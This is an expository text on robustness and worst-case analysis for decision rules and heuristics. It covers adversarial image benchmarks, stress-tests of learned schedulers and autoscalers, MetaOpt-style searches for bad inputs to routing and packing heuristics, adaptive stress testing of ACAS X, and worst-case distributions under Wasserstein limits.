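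Some losses consist of broken limits, and a single score can hide them. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, studied software that decides how to run services in a data centre. One program, an autoscaler published by Rossi and colleagues in 2019, learns how many copies of a service to run and how large to make them. Its score weights meeting agreed service levels at 0.90, computing resources at 0.09 and the number of changes it makes at 0.01. In undisturbed tests, it made about 1,500 changes per test window, against 56 for a simple threshold rule, but this difference barely affected the score.

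Khilji and colleagues argue that a service level should be treated as a constraint the system must meet, rather than as one term in a sum, where other terms could offset it. Image researchers do not face this choice because every test image counts equally.

### When the right answer moves

Under label invariance, a good classifier gives the same answer when the input changes slightly. This is often the wrong goal for a decision rule. Suppose the shop normally expects 100 customers. If a festival brings 140, the shop should order 40 more units, but if a software fault raises the forecast to 140 while demand stays at 100, it should not change its order. A shop that always orders 100 units is stable in both cases, but it loses 160 on festival day.

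Only the software fault fits the classifier formula, with true demand as the fixed label. For the festival, the designer has to recalculate the loss in the new circumstances. One way is to measure regret, which is the loss from the decision taken minus the loss from the best decision in the same circumstances. Ordering 100 has a regret of 0 when demand is 100 and a regret of 160 when demand is 140.

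Label invariance is only approximate for images as well. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original labels, which puts human accuracy near 90%. People disagreed with the label "horse" on one attacked image, for example. The leaderboard still counts it as an error if a network changes its answer on such an image.

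The realistic ceiling for robust accuracy is therefore closer to 90% than to 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted curves that predict robust accuracy from network size and the amount and quality of training data, and these curves level off near 90%. They estimate that reaching human performance by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

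### Plausible instead of invisible

The limit of 8 on the change to each colour value is a rough stand-in for what a person would fail to notice. Gilmer and colleagues observe that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to the eye but a large one by any of the usual norms.

In operations, a disturbance must be one that could happen, but it hardly matters whether people would notice it, since the rule often acts on numbers that nobody inspects. A jump from 100 customers to 300 is a valid test even though it is obvious, whereas a small fall from 2 to −1 is not, because the number of customers can't be negative. Khilji and colleagues therefore took their disturbances from production systems. They delayed the measurements by 10 seconds, based on the slowest 5% of readings in Borg, Google's cluster management system, and matched the lengths of computing jobs to Google's workload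 records.

The change in job lengths shifts a distribution, which an attacker on an image classifier cannot do. On CIFAR-10, for example, the attacker can alter every photograph slightly but cannot make trucks more common. Simulations often draw job lengths from an exponential distribution, in which about one job in 22,000 takes more than ten times the average. For two of their three systems, Khilji and colleagues switched to a Pareto-tailed distribution with an exponent of 1.5. In a standard Pareto distribution with that exponent, about one job in 164 is that long, although no single job looks abnormal.

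The 10-second delay caused trouble because each decision in a data centre affects later readings, whereas a classifier's answer has no effect on the next picture in the test. The threshold rule adds copies of a service when load is high and removes them when load is low. Its readings were accurate but ten seconds old, so it kept adding copies after there were enough and kept removing them after there were too few. The number of copies swung between the smallest and largest allowed, and load repeatedly reached about three times the intended level.

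### Who would attack this way?

Delays and long jobs come from ordinary operation, and Khilji and colleagues consider such disturbances more common than deliberate ones. Research on image classifiers has often cited security as its motivation. Gilmer and colleagues examined whether real attackers would behave as more than fifty of these papers assume, receiving a random image and changing it only within a small norm ball. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need changes that people cannot detect, and did not find one.

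The most common example in these papers was a stop sign, altered so subtly that only a self-driving car would misread it. Gilmer and colleagues replied that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. People who illegally stream boxing matches can crop the video to evade detection because their viewers don't mind. Spammers write messages from scratch, so their messages don't need to resemble an original.

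An attacker can also submit unaltered images and wait for a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and they note that many defences make it easier by raising the error rate on such images. The most robust current CIFAR-10 network mislabels 6.3% of unaltered images, more than twelve times the 0.5% error rate of the best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison.

A network that is robust inside the norm ball may also fail easily outside it. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits that withstood many attacks within the norm limit. Gilmer and colleagues ignored that limit and altered only the background, which left each digit easy to read but reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. They also drew a line at a random angle across each digit, and typically needed only six tries to cause an error.

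In a separate passage, co-author Ian Goodfellow took a different view of ordinary test errors, arguing that an error matters more if attackers can easily find it, repeat it and use it against many models. Errors caused by small perturbations often meet these conditions, so designers should weigh ordinary accuracy against robustness according to how often they expect an attack. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a particular defence was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The shop's four extra units had a similar break-even point, at one day in five.

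The critique is persuasive about attackers, but it doesn't weaken the case for planning against natural disturbances. A saboteur might find it easier to cut the power than to delay readings, but readings can also be delayed by natural causes, and an operator still has to deal with them.

### When a changed action does no harm

An attack that changes an image classifier's correct label causes an error, but a scheduler that is made to run job B before job A may perform just as well. Khilji and colleagues tested how much such changes matter in three influential systems that use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. The systems were DeepRM, which allocates computing resources to jobs, Decima, which schedules jobs whose parts depend on one another, and an autoscaler by Rossi and colleagues.

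Before running the disturbed tests, they recorded nine predictions, one for each of three systems under each of three disturbances: delayed readings, a heavier-tailed workload and hostile changes to the readings. In every case, they predicted that the learned rule would perform worse than a simple comparator supplied with its own software. They ran every comparison on 30 matched sets of conditions.

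The adversarial test altered DeepRM's inputs by up to 0.05 with a one-step gradient attack, while the comparator, a rule for packing jobs onto machines, received the true values. The attack changed DeepRM's preferred action in 69.8% of states. Without the attack, DeepRM's average slowdown, the time a job takes relative to the time it would need with no waiting, was 24.5 points lower than the comparator's. Under attack, it was 23.6 points lower. A benchmark that counted unchanged outputs, as image benchmarks in effect do, would have scored DeepRM as about 30% robust.

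The attack also changed the autoscaler's actions more than its results. It changed the action on 20.9% of steps, but the autoscaler's deficit against the threshold rule grew only from 85.8 to 91.0 cost units. Decima's probability of picking its original action fell from 0.341 to 0.279, but it still outperformed its comparator.

The cause is unknown, though an obvious explanation is that a scheduler has many nearly equivalent actions, so a switch seldom does much harm. If so, the attack should do more damage when there are fewer actions to choose from, but Khilji and colleagues detected no increase when they retrained DeepRM with three visible actions instead of ten. With only one visible action, DeepRM did not learn to schedule competently.

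These results do not show that DeepRM is safe from hostile inputs. The attack took one step along the slope at each decision and did not search for the series of changes that would slow the jobs most, so 23.6 is not a worst case. When Khilji and colleagues raised the limit from 0.05 to 0.2, the test run never finished.

The results also depend on which rule the learned autoscaler is compared with. With readings delayed by 10 seconds, it beat the threshold rule by 965 cost units. Khilji and colleagues also compared it with a rule modelled on the standard autoscaler in Kubernetes, widely used software for running services. Against that rule, its lead shrank to 23 units, and it lost in the other three conditions, including the undisturbed one.

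Seven of the nine predictions failed, but several of the failures came from weak comparators or from details of the test, so Khilji and colleagues don't read the result as good news for learned rules. Image researchers avoid this problem because the correct label gives them a fixed standard. A decision rule has no such standard unless someone can compute the best decision, so how robust it appears depends partly on what it is compared with.

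### Robust predictions without robust decisions

Many decision systems predict first and then optimise. A designer might try to protect such a system by making only the predictor robust. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan, 2026) compares this approach with making the decision step robust.

Making predictions more cautious does not always change the decision. For example, a company must ship 10 units and can use two routes, with predicted costs of 5 and 6 per unit. An ordinary optimiser sends all 10 units by the cheaper route. If a robust predictor adds a safety allowance of 3 to each cost, the predictions become 8 and 9, and all 10 units still take the same route.

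A robust decision step lets the adversary choose the errors in the costs after the company has chosen its shipments. Let w₁ and w₂ be the amounts sent by each route, and let the errors have a combined size, measured as straight-line distance, of at most 3. The worst total cost is then

5w₁ + 6w₂ + 3√(w₁² + w₂²).

Sending all 10 units by the cheaper route has a worst-case cost of 50 + 30 = 80. Sending 6.2 units by the cheaper route and 3.8 by the other lowers it to 75.6. The split costs more if the predictions are right, but it limits the damage from an error in either one.

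Caunhye and colleagues tested three methods on a random network with 10 junctions and 30 links, where the cost of each link was predicted from five features. They trained the methods on 100 clean observations. The standard method chooses its predictor by the regret of the resulting decisions and treats the predictions as correct. The second method plans with the highest plausible cost for each link, and the third makes the decision step robust. They then added random errors to the features to produce 100 corrupted copies of the data, and measured each method's regret.

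| Test | Standard method | Robust predictor | Robust decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 junctions, 30 links | Average 32.5 | Mostly 38 to 85 | Average 10.3 |
| Same network, uncertainty budget doubled | Average 32.4 | Median 33.1 | Below the standard method in all 100 runs |
| 20 junctions, 60 links | Average 28.6 | 11 to 43, better on average than the standard method | Average 7.8 |

On the original network, the robust predictor led to worse decisions than no protection. It roughly matched the standard method at the doubled budget and beat it on the larger network. So robust predictions don't reliably harm or protect decisions. Robust decisions did best in all three tests.

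The size of that advantage is less certain. The errors were random, so the experiment did not measure any method's worst case. Under the paper's formulas, the simulated costs vary around a value set by the average features rather than each observation's own, so the features carry no information about individual costs. This favours any method that reacts less to its predictions. The robust predictor in this study adds an allowance to each cost, whereas image researchers train robust classifiers on attacked inputs. A forecaster trained that way might do better.

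### What the image setting is good for

Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that norm balls have a great practical advantage. Every image in the ball around a photograph is given the photograph's label, so a computer can grade a classifier on any number of new inputs without a person labeling them. Goodfellow and two colleagues had proposed the norm-ball problem as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, hoping that its solutions would carry over to harder problems, but according to Gilmer and colleagues, they had not done so by 2018.

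Easy evaluation is still valuable because it lets researchers catch one another's mistakes. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that later turned out to be weaker than reported. More recently, the rival network's score was corrected on the leaderboard.

Reported results are much harder to check for decision rules than for image classifiers. Decima's developers reported a 21% improvement over tuned scheduling rules on a cluster of 25 machines, but the software they released contains only a simulator, not the cluster test. When Khilji and colleagues trained Decima in that simulator, the improvement over the strongest comparator in its standard evaluation was 3.0%. The two figures come from different tests, so the 3.0% does not refute the 21%, but nobody can confirm the 21% with the released software. A common benchmark for schedulers would have to specify the loss, the disturbances and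 the comparator, all of which CIFAR-10 researchers get with almost no effort.

Images therefore remain convenient for testing new ideas, including adversaries that choose whole distributions. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks*, for example, tests its method on image classifiers from RobustBench. Success on these classifiers shows that the optimisation works, but not that the same adversary would find a realistic disturbance for a warehouse or a power grid.

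The contrast between classifiers and decision rules also disappears whenever someone acts on the label. Losing an important email is worse than letting spam through, and designers of spam filters already weight the two errors differently. In a self-driving car, the label the classifier gives a stop sign matters because of what the car does next. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the car must cope with signs that are missing or have blown over, so its control system has to be safe even when the classifier detects no sign. A car that slows down at every junction it cannot identify would handle both the fallen sign and the subtly altered one, even if its classifier recognised neither.

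## How is a worst-case input found?

The shop's worst input can be found by calculating the loss at each end of the range, because a bowl-shaped loss is highest at one of the ends. With several uncertain quantities, the range becomes a box, and a bowl-shaped loss is highest at one of its corners. Each added quantity doubles the number of corners, so a box for ten demands has 1,024 and a box for 100 demands has about 10³⁰. Many rules also have losses that are not bowl-shaped, so the worst input may lie anywhere in the set, and analysts have to search for it.

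The loss at any input a search finds is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because U may contain an input with a higher loss. Someone who tests the shop's margin of 24 on errors of −20, 0 and +20 finds a highest cost of 44, but the worst cost between −40 and +40 is 64. When a search finds a high loss, anyone can confirm the failure by rerunning the rule on that input. If the search finds only low losses, the rule may be good or the search may have been poor, and only a proof that covers all of U can establish which.

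*A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways to pose the search. The analyst can limit the disturbance and look for the highest loss, or define failure and look for the smallest disturbance that causes it. The paper also distinguishes white-box searches, which use the rule's inner workings, from black-box searches, which use only its outputs.

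### Following the slope

Projected gradient ascent is the standard white-box method. It starts from some allowed input x₀ and repeats the step

xₜ₊₁ = Π_U(xₜ + η ∇ₓC(θ, xₜ)).

The gradient ∇ₓC lists how fast the loss rises as each part of the input increases, and η sets the length of the step. If the step leaves the uncertainty set, the projection Π_U replaces the new point with the nearest point inside.

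Suppose the shop keeps a margin of 20 and the search starts from an error of 0 with η = 10. At that error the shop has stock left over, so the loss rises by 1 for each unit that the error falls. The search moves to −10, −20, −30 and −40, and the projection then holds it at −40, where the cost is 60. The worst error is +40, which costs 80, but the search misses it because the loss at first falls as the error rises from 0.

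The usual remedy is to restart from many random points. Any start above +20 climbs to +40, and a quarter of the range lies above +20, so ten restarts find the true worst case with a probability of 94%. Restarting quickly becomes less effective as the number of quantities grows. If ten such shops hold separate stock, a single start has to be above +20 in all ten, which happens about once in a million tries. A typical start finds a total cost of about 650 instead of the true worst case of 800. The analyst could search each shop separately here, but not when the shops share a truck or a warehouse.

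The method requires the slope of the loss with respect to the input. An image classifier's slope can be computed from the network alone, but a decision rule's slope also depends on what its action does in the world, so the analyst needs a differentiable model of the system it acts on, such as a warehouse or power grid.

Many operational rules have no useful slope. Suppose the shop must order whole cartons of 40 and buys just enough to cover the forecast. Demand is 100, and a fault can shift the forecast by up to 25 either way. With the correct forecast, the shop buys three cartons and has 20 units left over, at a cost of 20. Small changes in the forecast don't alter the order, so the slope is zero and the search stays where it started. But a forecast of 80 or less cuts the order to two cartons and raises the cost to 80.

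Some neural networks also have misleading gradients, which make gradient attacks perform poorly. Dreossi and colleagues describe how an attacker can replace the layers that cause this with a smooth approximation and follow the approximation's gradient instead.

### Searching in a simulator

When no slope is available, analysts can run the rule in a simulator and use only the results. Random search would do well on the carton problem because a tenth of the possible forecasts cause the cost of 80, so twenty random tries have an 88% chance of finding one. Evolutionary search keeps the most damaging inputs so far, combines and alters them, and tests the new inputs. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the results and next tries an input where the model predicts a high loss or is very uncertain. It suits simulators that take minutes or hours per run.

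*PathFuzzing* (2025) uses evolutionary search to find the inputs that make a computer program use the most resources. Each candidate is a path through the program's branches, and a second program calculates the resources that path uses. As with every method of this kind, the search may return inputs that fall short of the worst case.

In systems that act over time, a search for the highest loss often turns up something useless. A car coming the other way can always swerve into your lane at the last moment, and no driver or computer could avoid the collision. Adaptive stress testing therefore asks for the most likely way to fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, write the problem as

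maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … , subject to the run ending in a failure.

Here sₜ is the state of the simulation at step t, xₜ is the disturbance at that step, and p is its probability density under a model of the environment. Unlike the plain min-max problem, this one takes probabilities into account. All failures count equally, and the adversary searches for the most likely one.

The search learns from a reward to which each step adds log p(x | s). Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, a higher sum of these terms means a more likely run. A run that ends in failure also receives a large bonus. A run that ends safely receives a penalty that increases with its distance from failure, so a near miss is penalized less than an uneventful run.

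Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that watches for other aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. The US aviation regulator had supplied it as compiled software whose internal state the researchers could not see. They controlled the simulation through the seeds of its random number generator. A given series of seeds always produces the same flight, so the search could return to any moment by replaying the seeds that led there. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that they used seeds because the simulator combines models of sensors, aircraft and pilots, and controlling each of them explicitly would be impractical.

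The search used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of seed sequences. On each pass, it follows the branches with the highest average reward so far, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried. It then adds a new seed, completes the flight at random and updates the averages along the path. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

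The search found 18 near collisions in 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 passes per encounter, and 25 in 100 encounters among three aircraft. These counts are not failure rates, because the encounters began in positions likely to lead to trouble and the search then steered the pilots. It is more informative to compare the search with ordinary random simulation, which found no near collisions when given the same computing time on two-aircraft encounters.

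In several of the failures, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to react, so the aircraft told to climb was by then the lower one and climbed towards the other. Other failures involved three aircraft. The system's messages settle which aircraft climbs and which descends one pair at a time, and in some of these cases the messages conflicted for all three. Each aircraft then received the same instruction, and they closed in without separating vertically. The developers confirmed that this was a known problem, which is good evidence for the method because it had found a real fault without seeing the code.

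Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and its predecessor TCAS side by side, rewarding the search when one failed and the other did not. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 near collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with TCAS. These counts depend on how effective the search is at finding each system's failures. Large sets of simulated encounters provide stronger evidence that ACAS X is safer, because it lowered the probability of a near collision in them by 17% to 54%.

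A search for the most likely failure depends on an accurate probability model. Several of the near collisions involved a pilot suddenly accelerating towards the other aircraft. Lee and colleagues judged this even rarer than their model implied, partly because the simulation left out the early warnings that pilots receive. The search found no near collision in 82 two-aircraft encounters, but this does not show that none was possible, because the search may have missed one.

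Engineers have since applied adaptive stress testing to flight management systems, self-driving cars and language models, according to the review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025). The review also notes that stress tests give no guarantee, because they don't cover every scenario.

### Maximising the gap to the best decision

Some inputs cause a high loss under any rule. If customers ask a network to carry twice as much data as its cables can hold, every rule will leave at least half of it undelivered. The adversary can therefore search for the input with the highest regret rather than the highest loss, where regret is the rule's loss minus the lowest loss possible on that input. This is a bilevel problem, because evaluating each candidate input requires solving other optimization problems.

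Namyar, Arzani and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization*, built a tool called MetaOpt for such problems. It analyses heuristics, the fast approximate rules that operators use when the best answer takes too long to compute. With H(I) for the heuristic's result on input I and H′(I) for the best possible result, MetaOpt solves

max over I in U of [H′(I) − H(I)].

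One of the heuristics is demand pinning, which Microsoft has used to route data across its wide-area network. It sends every demand at or below a threshold along its shortest path, then divides the remaining capacity among the larger demands as well as possible. This saves time because most demands are small.

Suppose the links from A to B and from B to C each carry 100 units, and a detour from A to C carries 50. Customers want to send 100 from A to B, 100 from B to C and 50 from A to C. With a threshold of 50, demand pinning sends the small demand through B. That leaves room for only 50 of each large demand, so the network carries 150. The best plan sends the small demand by the detour and carries all 250.

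Standard solvers cannot handle this kind of nested problem directly. For example, a rule might send as much of a demand d as fits on a link of capacity 100, which means it picks the largest flow f that satisfies f ≤ d and f ≤ 100. Because the outer problem searches for cases where the rule does poorly, a solver given only these two limits would set f to 0 and report a huge gap that the real rule never produces.

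MetaOpt rewrites the inner problem as a set of constraints that only its true solution satisfies. In the example, the rewrite adds two multipliers λ and μ, neither negative, with λ + μ ≥ 1, and requires

f = λd + 100μ.

The right side is at least the smaller of d and 100, and f is at most that, so the two sides can be equal only when f is the flow the rule would choose. This rewrite uses the duality theorem of linear programming, which pairs every maximisation with a minimisation that has the same optimal value. An alternative rewrite uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a list of equations and inequalities that hold at the optimum. The best possible result H′ needs no rewriting, because the outer problem already maximises it.

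The product λd is still difficult to handle because both factors are unknown. MetaOpt can restrict each demand to a few preset values, such as zero, the pinning threshold and the maximum, which turns the product into a choice among a few cases. Namyar and colleagues noticed that the worst demands on small networks tended to take these extreme values. On one network small enough to check, the restriction reduced the gap found for demand pinning by 4%. For large networks, MetaOpt also splits the network into clusters, finds bad demands within each, and then adds demands between pairs of clusters.

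They tested demand pinning and a second routing heuristic, POP, on five networks. POP divides the demands at random into groups, gives each group an equal share of every link and solves the groups separately. Because POP is random, MetaOpt searched for demands that were bad on average over five random divisions. With fewer divisions, it found demands that were bad for those divisions but not for others. The table gives the gaps as a share of each network's total link capacity.

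| Network | Nodes | Gap for demand pinning | Gap for POP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAN | 8 | 2.3% | 22.1% |
| Abilene | 10 | 12.7% | 17.3% |
| B4 | 12 | 13.2% | 17.9% |
| Uninett2010 | 74 | 28.4% | 20.2% |
| Cogentco | 197 | 33.9% | 20.8% |

The gap can stay large even when the search is limited to more realistic demands. Real traffic is sparse, and most of it travels short distances. When Namyar and colleagues allowed large demands on Cogentco only between nodes at most four links apart, the share of node pairs with any traffic fell from 54% to 12%, but the gap for demand pinning fell only from 33.9% to 33.4%.

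Bin packing means fitting items into as few bins as possible, as when a data centre assigns jobs to machines. The heuristic repeatedly puts the largest remaining item in the first bin with room. Mathematicians took decades to establish the exact worst case when each item's size is a single number. MetaOpt found the same critical example, in which six bins are enough but the heuristic uses eight. With at most 20 items and sizes in multiples of 5% of a bin, the worst case it found used seven bins, so the theoretical limit was too pessimistic for that setting.

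Less was known about items with two dimensions, such as memory and processing power. In the best published example, 24 items made the heuristic use six bins when four were enough. MetaOpt found an example in which only 12 items made it use eight bins instead of four. Namyar and colleagues saw a pattern in these examples and proved that for any optimal number of bins above one, some input makes the heuristic use at least twice as many.

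The third field was packet scheduling, where a network switch should send urgent packets first. SP-PIFO approximates a perfectly sorted queue with a few simple queues. MetaOpt found a sequence of packets for which SP-PIFO delayed the most urgent packets three times as long as perfect sorting would. It also compared SP-PIFO with another approximation, AIFO, by counting how often an urgent packet ended up behind less urgent ones. One sequence of 18 packets produced 6 such cases for SP-PIFO and 37 for AIFO, while another produced 24 for SP-PIFO and 11 for AIFO. Neither heuristic is better on every input, so an operator choosing between them has to consider which kind of traffic is more likely.

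### From bad inputs to better rules

The bad inputs for demand pinning contained many small demands between distant places. Each one uses capacity on every link along its path, and that capacity could have served several larger demands between neighbours. Namyar and colleagues therefore changed the heuristic to pin a small demand only if its endpoints are close together. With a size threshold of 1% of average link capacity and a distance limit of four links, the gap that MetaOpt found was 12.5 times smaller. However, the change leaves more demands for the slower optimizer to handle.

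Running demand pinning and POP side by side and keeping the better result shrank the gap by only 6%. The two heuristics fail on different inputs, but MetaOpt found demands that triggered both weaknesses at once. Testing the combination only on inputs already known to be bad for each heuristic would have made it look far safer than it is.

The figure of 12.5 comes from comparing two lower bounds. When MetaOpt searches large networks using preset demand values and separate clusters, it does not prove that it has found the largest gap, so part of the apparent improvement could be because the modified heuristic's bad inputs are harder to find. Still, the explanation in terms of long paths makes a real improvement likely, and the same search did expose the weakness of the combined heuristic.

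Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs*, used a language model to redesign the heuristic. Their system, Robusta, starts from demand pinning and uses MetaOpt-style analysis to find groups of inputs where it performs badly. The language model turns these into suggestions and writes a specialised heuristic for each group. For one group, it wrote a heuristic that serves the largest demands first. In the worst case, the resulting heuristics performed about 28 times better than those produced by FunSearch, an earlier method that evolves programs by scoring them on random inputs. Heuristics designed on a medium-sized network also cut the worst shortfall on a network of 196 nodes from 46% to 27%.

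The factor of 28 warrants considerable caution because the new heuristics may have bad inputs of their own, as the combination of demand pinning and POP did. Nobody looked for such inputs. During the search, Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues scored every new heuristic on inputs chosen to hurt the original one, because MetaOpt needs a mathematical model of each heuristic and the language model could not produce one.

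### When there is no mathematical model

Writing such a model is the main difficulty in using MetaOpt. For example, picking out the largest fifth of all demands takes a few lines of ordinary code but is awkward to express as constraints, because the solver has not yet fixed the demands. MetaOpt also cannot handle some learned rules, such as a neural network followed by a step that repairs its output.

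*Heuristic Analysis from Source Code via Symbolic-Guided Optimization* (Karimi, Kakarla and colleagues, 2026) works from the heuristic's source code instead. Its tool, MetaEase, still needs a mathematical model of the best possible result, but one model serves every heuristic for the same task. MetaEase repeatedly adjusts the input to widen the gap between the best result and the heuristic's. It follows the slope of the gap, which is the slope of the best result minus the slope of the heuristic's. It estimates the slope of the best result using duality, which avoids solving the full problem again at each step. To estimate the heuristic's slope, it runs the heuristic on inputs near the current one, fits a smooth curve to the results and takes the slope of that curve.

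The search's starting points matter most. On a toy network with five demands, ordinary hill climbing found no gap from four random starts after 20 minutes each. From a fifth start, chosen by hand, it found a gap of 398 in five minutes. MetaEase automates that choice by tracing the branches in the code and producing one starting input for each route through them. These starts gave gaps up to 44 times larger than random ones. MetaEase matched or beat MetaOpt in 60% of experiments and came within about 35% in the rest.

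*Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control* (Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) presents LENS, which works on rules that have neither a model nor readable code. LENS needs only a way to run the rule and score its result. It uses reinforcement learning to find which edits to an input widen the gap. After each edit, it moves the input to the nearest allowed point, as projected gradient ascent does. Once it has a rough pattern, it replaces each part of the input in turn with other values to see how much the gap shrinks. It then freezes the parts that matter most and keeps searching over the others. Without this refinement, the gaps it found were several times smaller in some tests.

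When tested on demand pinning, LENS eventually found the same gap as MetaOpt but took longer. It also found a gap 3.75 times as large as the one MetaEase found in the same time. This is hard to reconcile with the shortfall of at most about 35% that MetaEase's developers reported, so rankings of these tools probably depend a good deal on time limits and settings.

A router built on a language model scored above 99.5% on ordinary held-out traffic, but LENS found demands on which it fell short of the best routing by 57.5% of the network's total link capacity. The gap was 15.4% when Alizadeh and colleagues kept each demand, and the total, within the highest values in the training data. Most of the larger gap therefore came from traffic heavier than any in the training data, but even the smaller gap is far larger than the test score would suggest. Namyar, Schapira and colleagues report a similar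 contrast in *End-to-End Performance Analysis of Learning-enabled Systems*. They modelled only parts of a learned routing system and found inputs on which it did six times worse than the optimum.

### The smallest disturbance that causes failure

All these searches need an uncertainty set, and its size is often hard to justify. The analyst can avoid choosing a size by defining failure and finding the smallest disturbance that can cause it. Suppose the owner of the shop, with a margin of 24, can't afford a day that costs more than 80. The cost reaches 80 at an error of −56 or +44, so the smallest disturbance that reaches the limit is 44. The owner can then compare 44 with the errors in the records.

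In *Identifying the Smallest Adversarial Load Perturbations that Render DC-OPF Infeasible*, Chevalier and Wheeler (2025) study this question for power grids. Grid operators solve a dispatch problem to decide how much each generator should produce so that output matches demand and no generator or line exceeds its limits. DC-OPF is a widely used version of this problem with simplified, linear equations. Failure means that no set of generator outputs meets demand within these limits.

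The difficulty is expressing "no solution exists" in a form that a solver can use. For example, suppose a single generator can produce at most 100 and has to cover a demand of 90 + δ. Its output p must satisfy p − 100 ≤ 0 and 90 + δ − p ≤ 0. Adding the two inequalities eliminates p and leaves δ − 10 ≤ 0. If δ is more than 10, this is false, so no output can satisfy both inequalities.

Farkas' lemma extends the trick to any number of linear limits. Write them as Ap + Bδ + c ≤ 0, where p lists the generator outputs and δ the changes in load. No p satisfies them exactly when there are weights μ, none negative, with

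Aᵀμ = 0 and μᵀ(Bδ + c) > 0.

The first condition cancels the generator outputs, and the second makes what remains a contradiction. The adversary looks for the smallest δ, measured as straight-line distance, for which such weights exist.

The weights multiply the unknown load changes, which makes the problem hard in the same way as MetaOpt's. A solver can find failing disturbances quickly, but each one gives only an upper limit on the size of the smallest. On a grid with 14 nodes, a leading commercial solver found the smallest failing disturbance, but after an hour it still could not rule out disturbances of almost any smaller size.

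Chevalier and Wheeler got their guarantee by assuming that the generators follow a simple response, p = p₀ + Gδ, in which outputs start at p₀ and change in fixed proportion to the load changes δ. If this response stays within every limit for all disturbances up to some size, no disturbance of that size can make the problem unsolvable. In the small example, an output fixed at 95 covers increases of up to 5. An output that starts at 95 and rises by half of any increase covers increases of up to 10, which is also the size of the smallest failing disturbance. For each limit, a short formula gives the disturbance size at which the response would break it, and the solver chooses p₀ and G to make the smallest of these sizes as large as possible.

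If the attack and the defence have the same size, that size is the exact answer. The two matched to within 1% on six of seven test grids, in under a second each. On the seventh, with 118 nodes, the smallest known attack had a size of 0.76 and the best defence had a size of 0.64, so the answer lies between them. On a 57-node grid, the smallest attack raised some loads and lowered others by small amounts across the network, so an operator who watched only total demand could easily miss it.

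Chevalier and Wheeler acknowledge that the method will not scale well to grids with many thousands of nodes. It also tests the grid more than it tests any particular decision rule, because it lets every generator respond as well as possible and at no cost. A disturbance it finds would defeat every dispatch rule, but a given rule may fail under a much smaller one. In the small example, a rule that holds output at 95 fails once demand rises by more than 5, which is half the rise the generator could have covered.

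## How is a worst-case distribution found?

An adversary who picks a distribution must decide where to move every record, rather than a single input, within one shared limit. In the order-2 Wasserstein ball of radius 5 around the shop's records, for example, the errors of −20, 0 and +20 may move by any amounts whose squares average at most 25. A direct search is infeasible with thousands of records and dozens of uncertain quantities, so the usual method replaces the limit with a penalty for moving records.

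### A price instead of an allowance

For a fixed rule θ, the penalised problem lets the adversary choose any distribution P but charges for its distance from the nominal one:

max over P of { E[C(θ, v)] − W₂(P, P₀)² / (2γ) }, with v drawn from P.

A small γ makes movement expensive and keeps P close to the records, while a large γ makes it cheap.

The squared distance W₂² is the average squared distance that probability travels under the cheapest plan. The adversary's score is therefore an average over records: the loss at the place where each record ends up, minus the price of getting it there. Without a shared limit, the destination of one record no longer restricts the others, so the adversary can solve for each record x separately. The score becomes

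E[ max over v of { C(θ, v) − ‖v − x‖² / (2γ) } ], with x drawn from P₀.

This is the dual form, which *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) derives in much this way. It replaces a search over all distributions with one ordinary maximisation per record. The worst expected loss in a ball of radius δ is the minimum over γ of the dual form plus δ²/(2γ). Every other γ gives an upper bound.

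In the shop example, the gain is 1 for each unit a surplus-side record moves down and 4 for each unit a shortage-side record moves up. A record stops where the penalty for moving one more unit equals the gain, which is γ below its starting point or 4γ above it. Moving up gives a larger net gain than moving down for records that start above b − 1.5γ.

With a margin of 23.75 and γ = 2.5, the error of −20 moves to −22.5 and the error of 0 moves to −2.5. The error of +20 is exactly at the threshold, so moving it to 17.5 or to 30 is equally good for the adversary. To use exactly the full allowance, the adversary moves 60% of the probability at +20 to 30 and the rest to 17.5. The average score is 25, and adding δ²/(2γ) = 5 gives 30, the worst cost listed earlier for this ball. With γ = 1, the same calculation gives 36.75, a valid but looser bound.

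### When the price is too low

Suppose the loss is C(θ, v) = (v − θ)²/2, so that it grows with the square of the gap between the rule and the outcome. For a record x, the adversary maximises

(v − θ)²/2 − (v − x)²/(2γ).

At the maximum the slope is zero, so v − θ = (v − x)/γ, which gives

v = (x − γθ) / (1 − γ).

With θ = 0, x = 1 and γ = 0.5, the record moves to v = 2, which raises the loss from 0.5 to 2 and incurs a penalty of 1. With γ = 0.9, the record moves to v = 10. At γ = 1, the squared terms cancel and the loss minus the penalty is v − 0.5, which increases without limit. Above 1, the loss grows faster than the penalty. No worst case therefore exists when γ ≥ 1.

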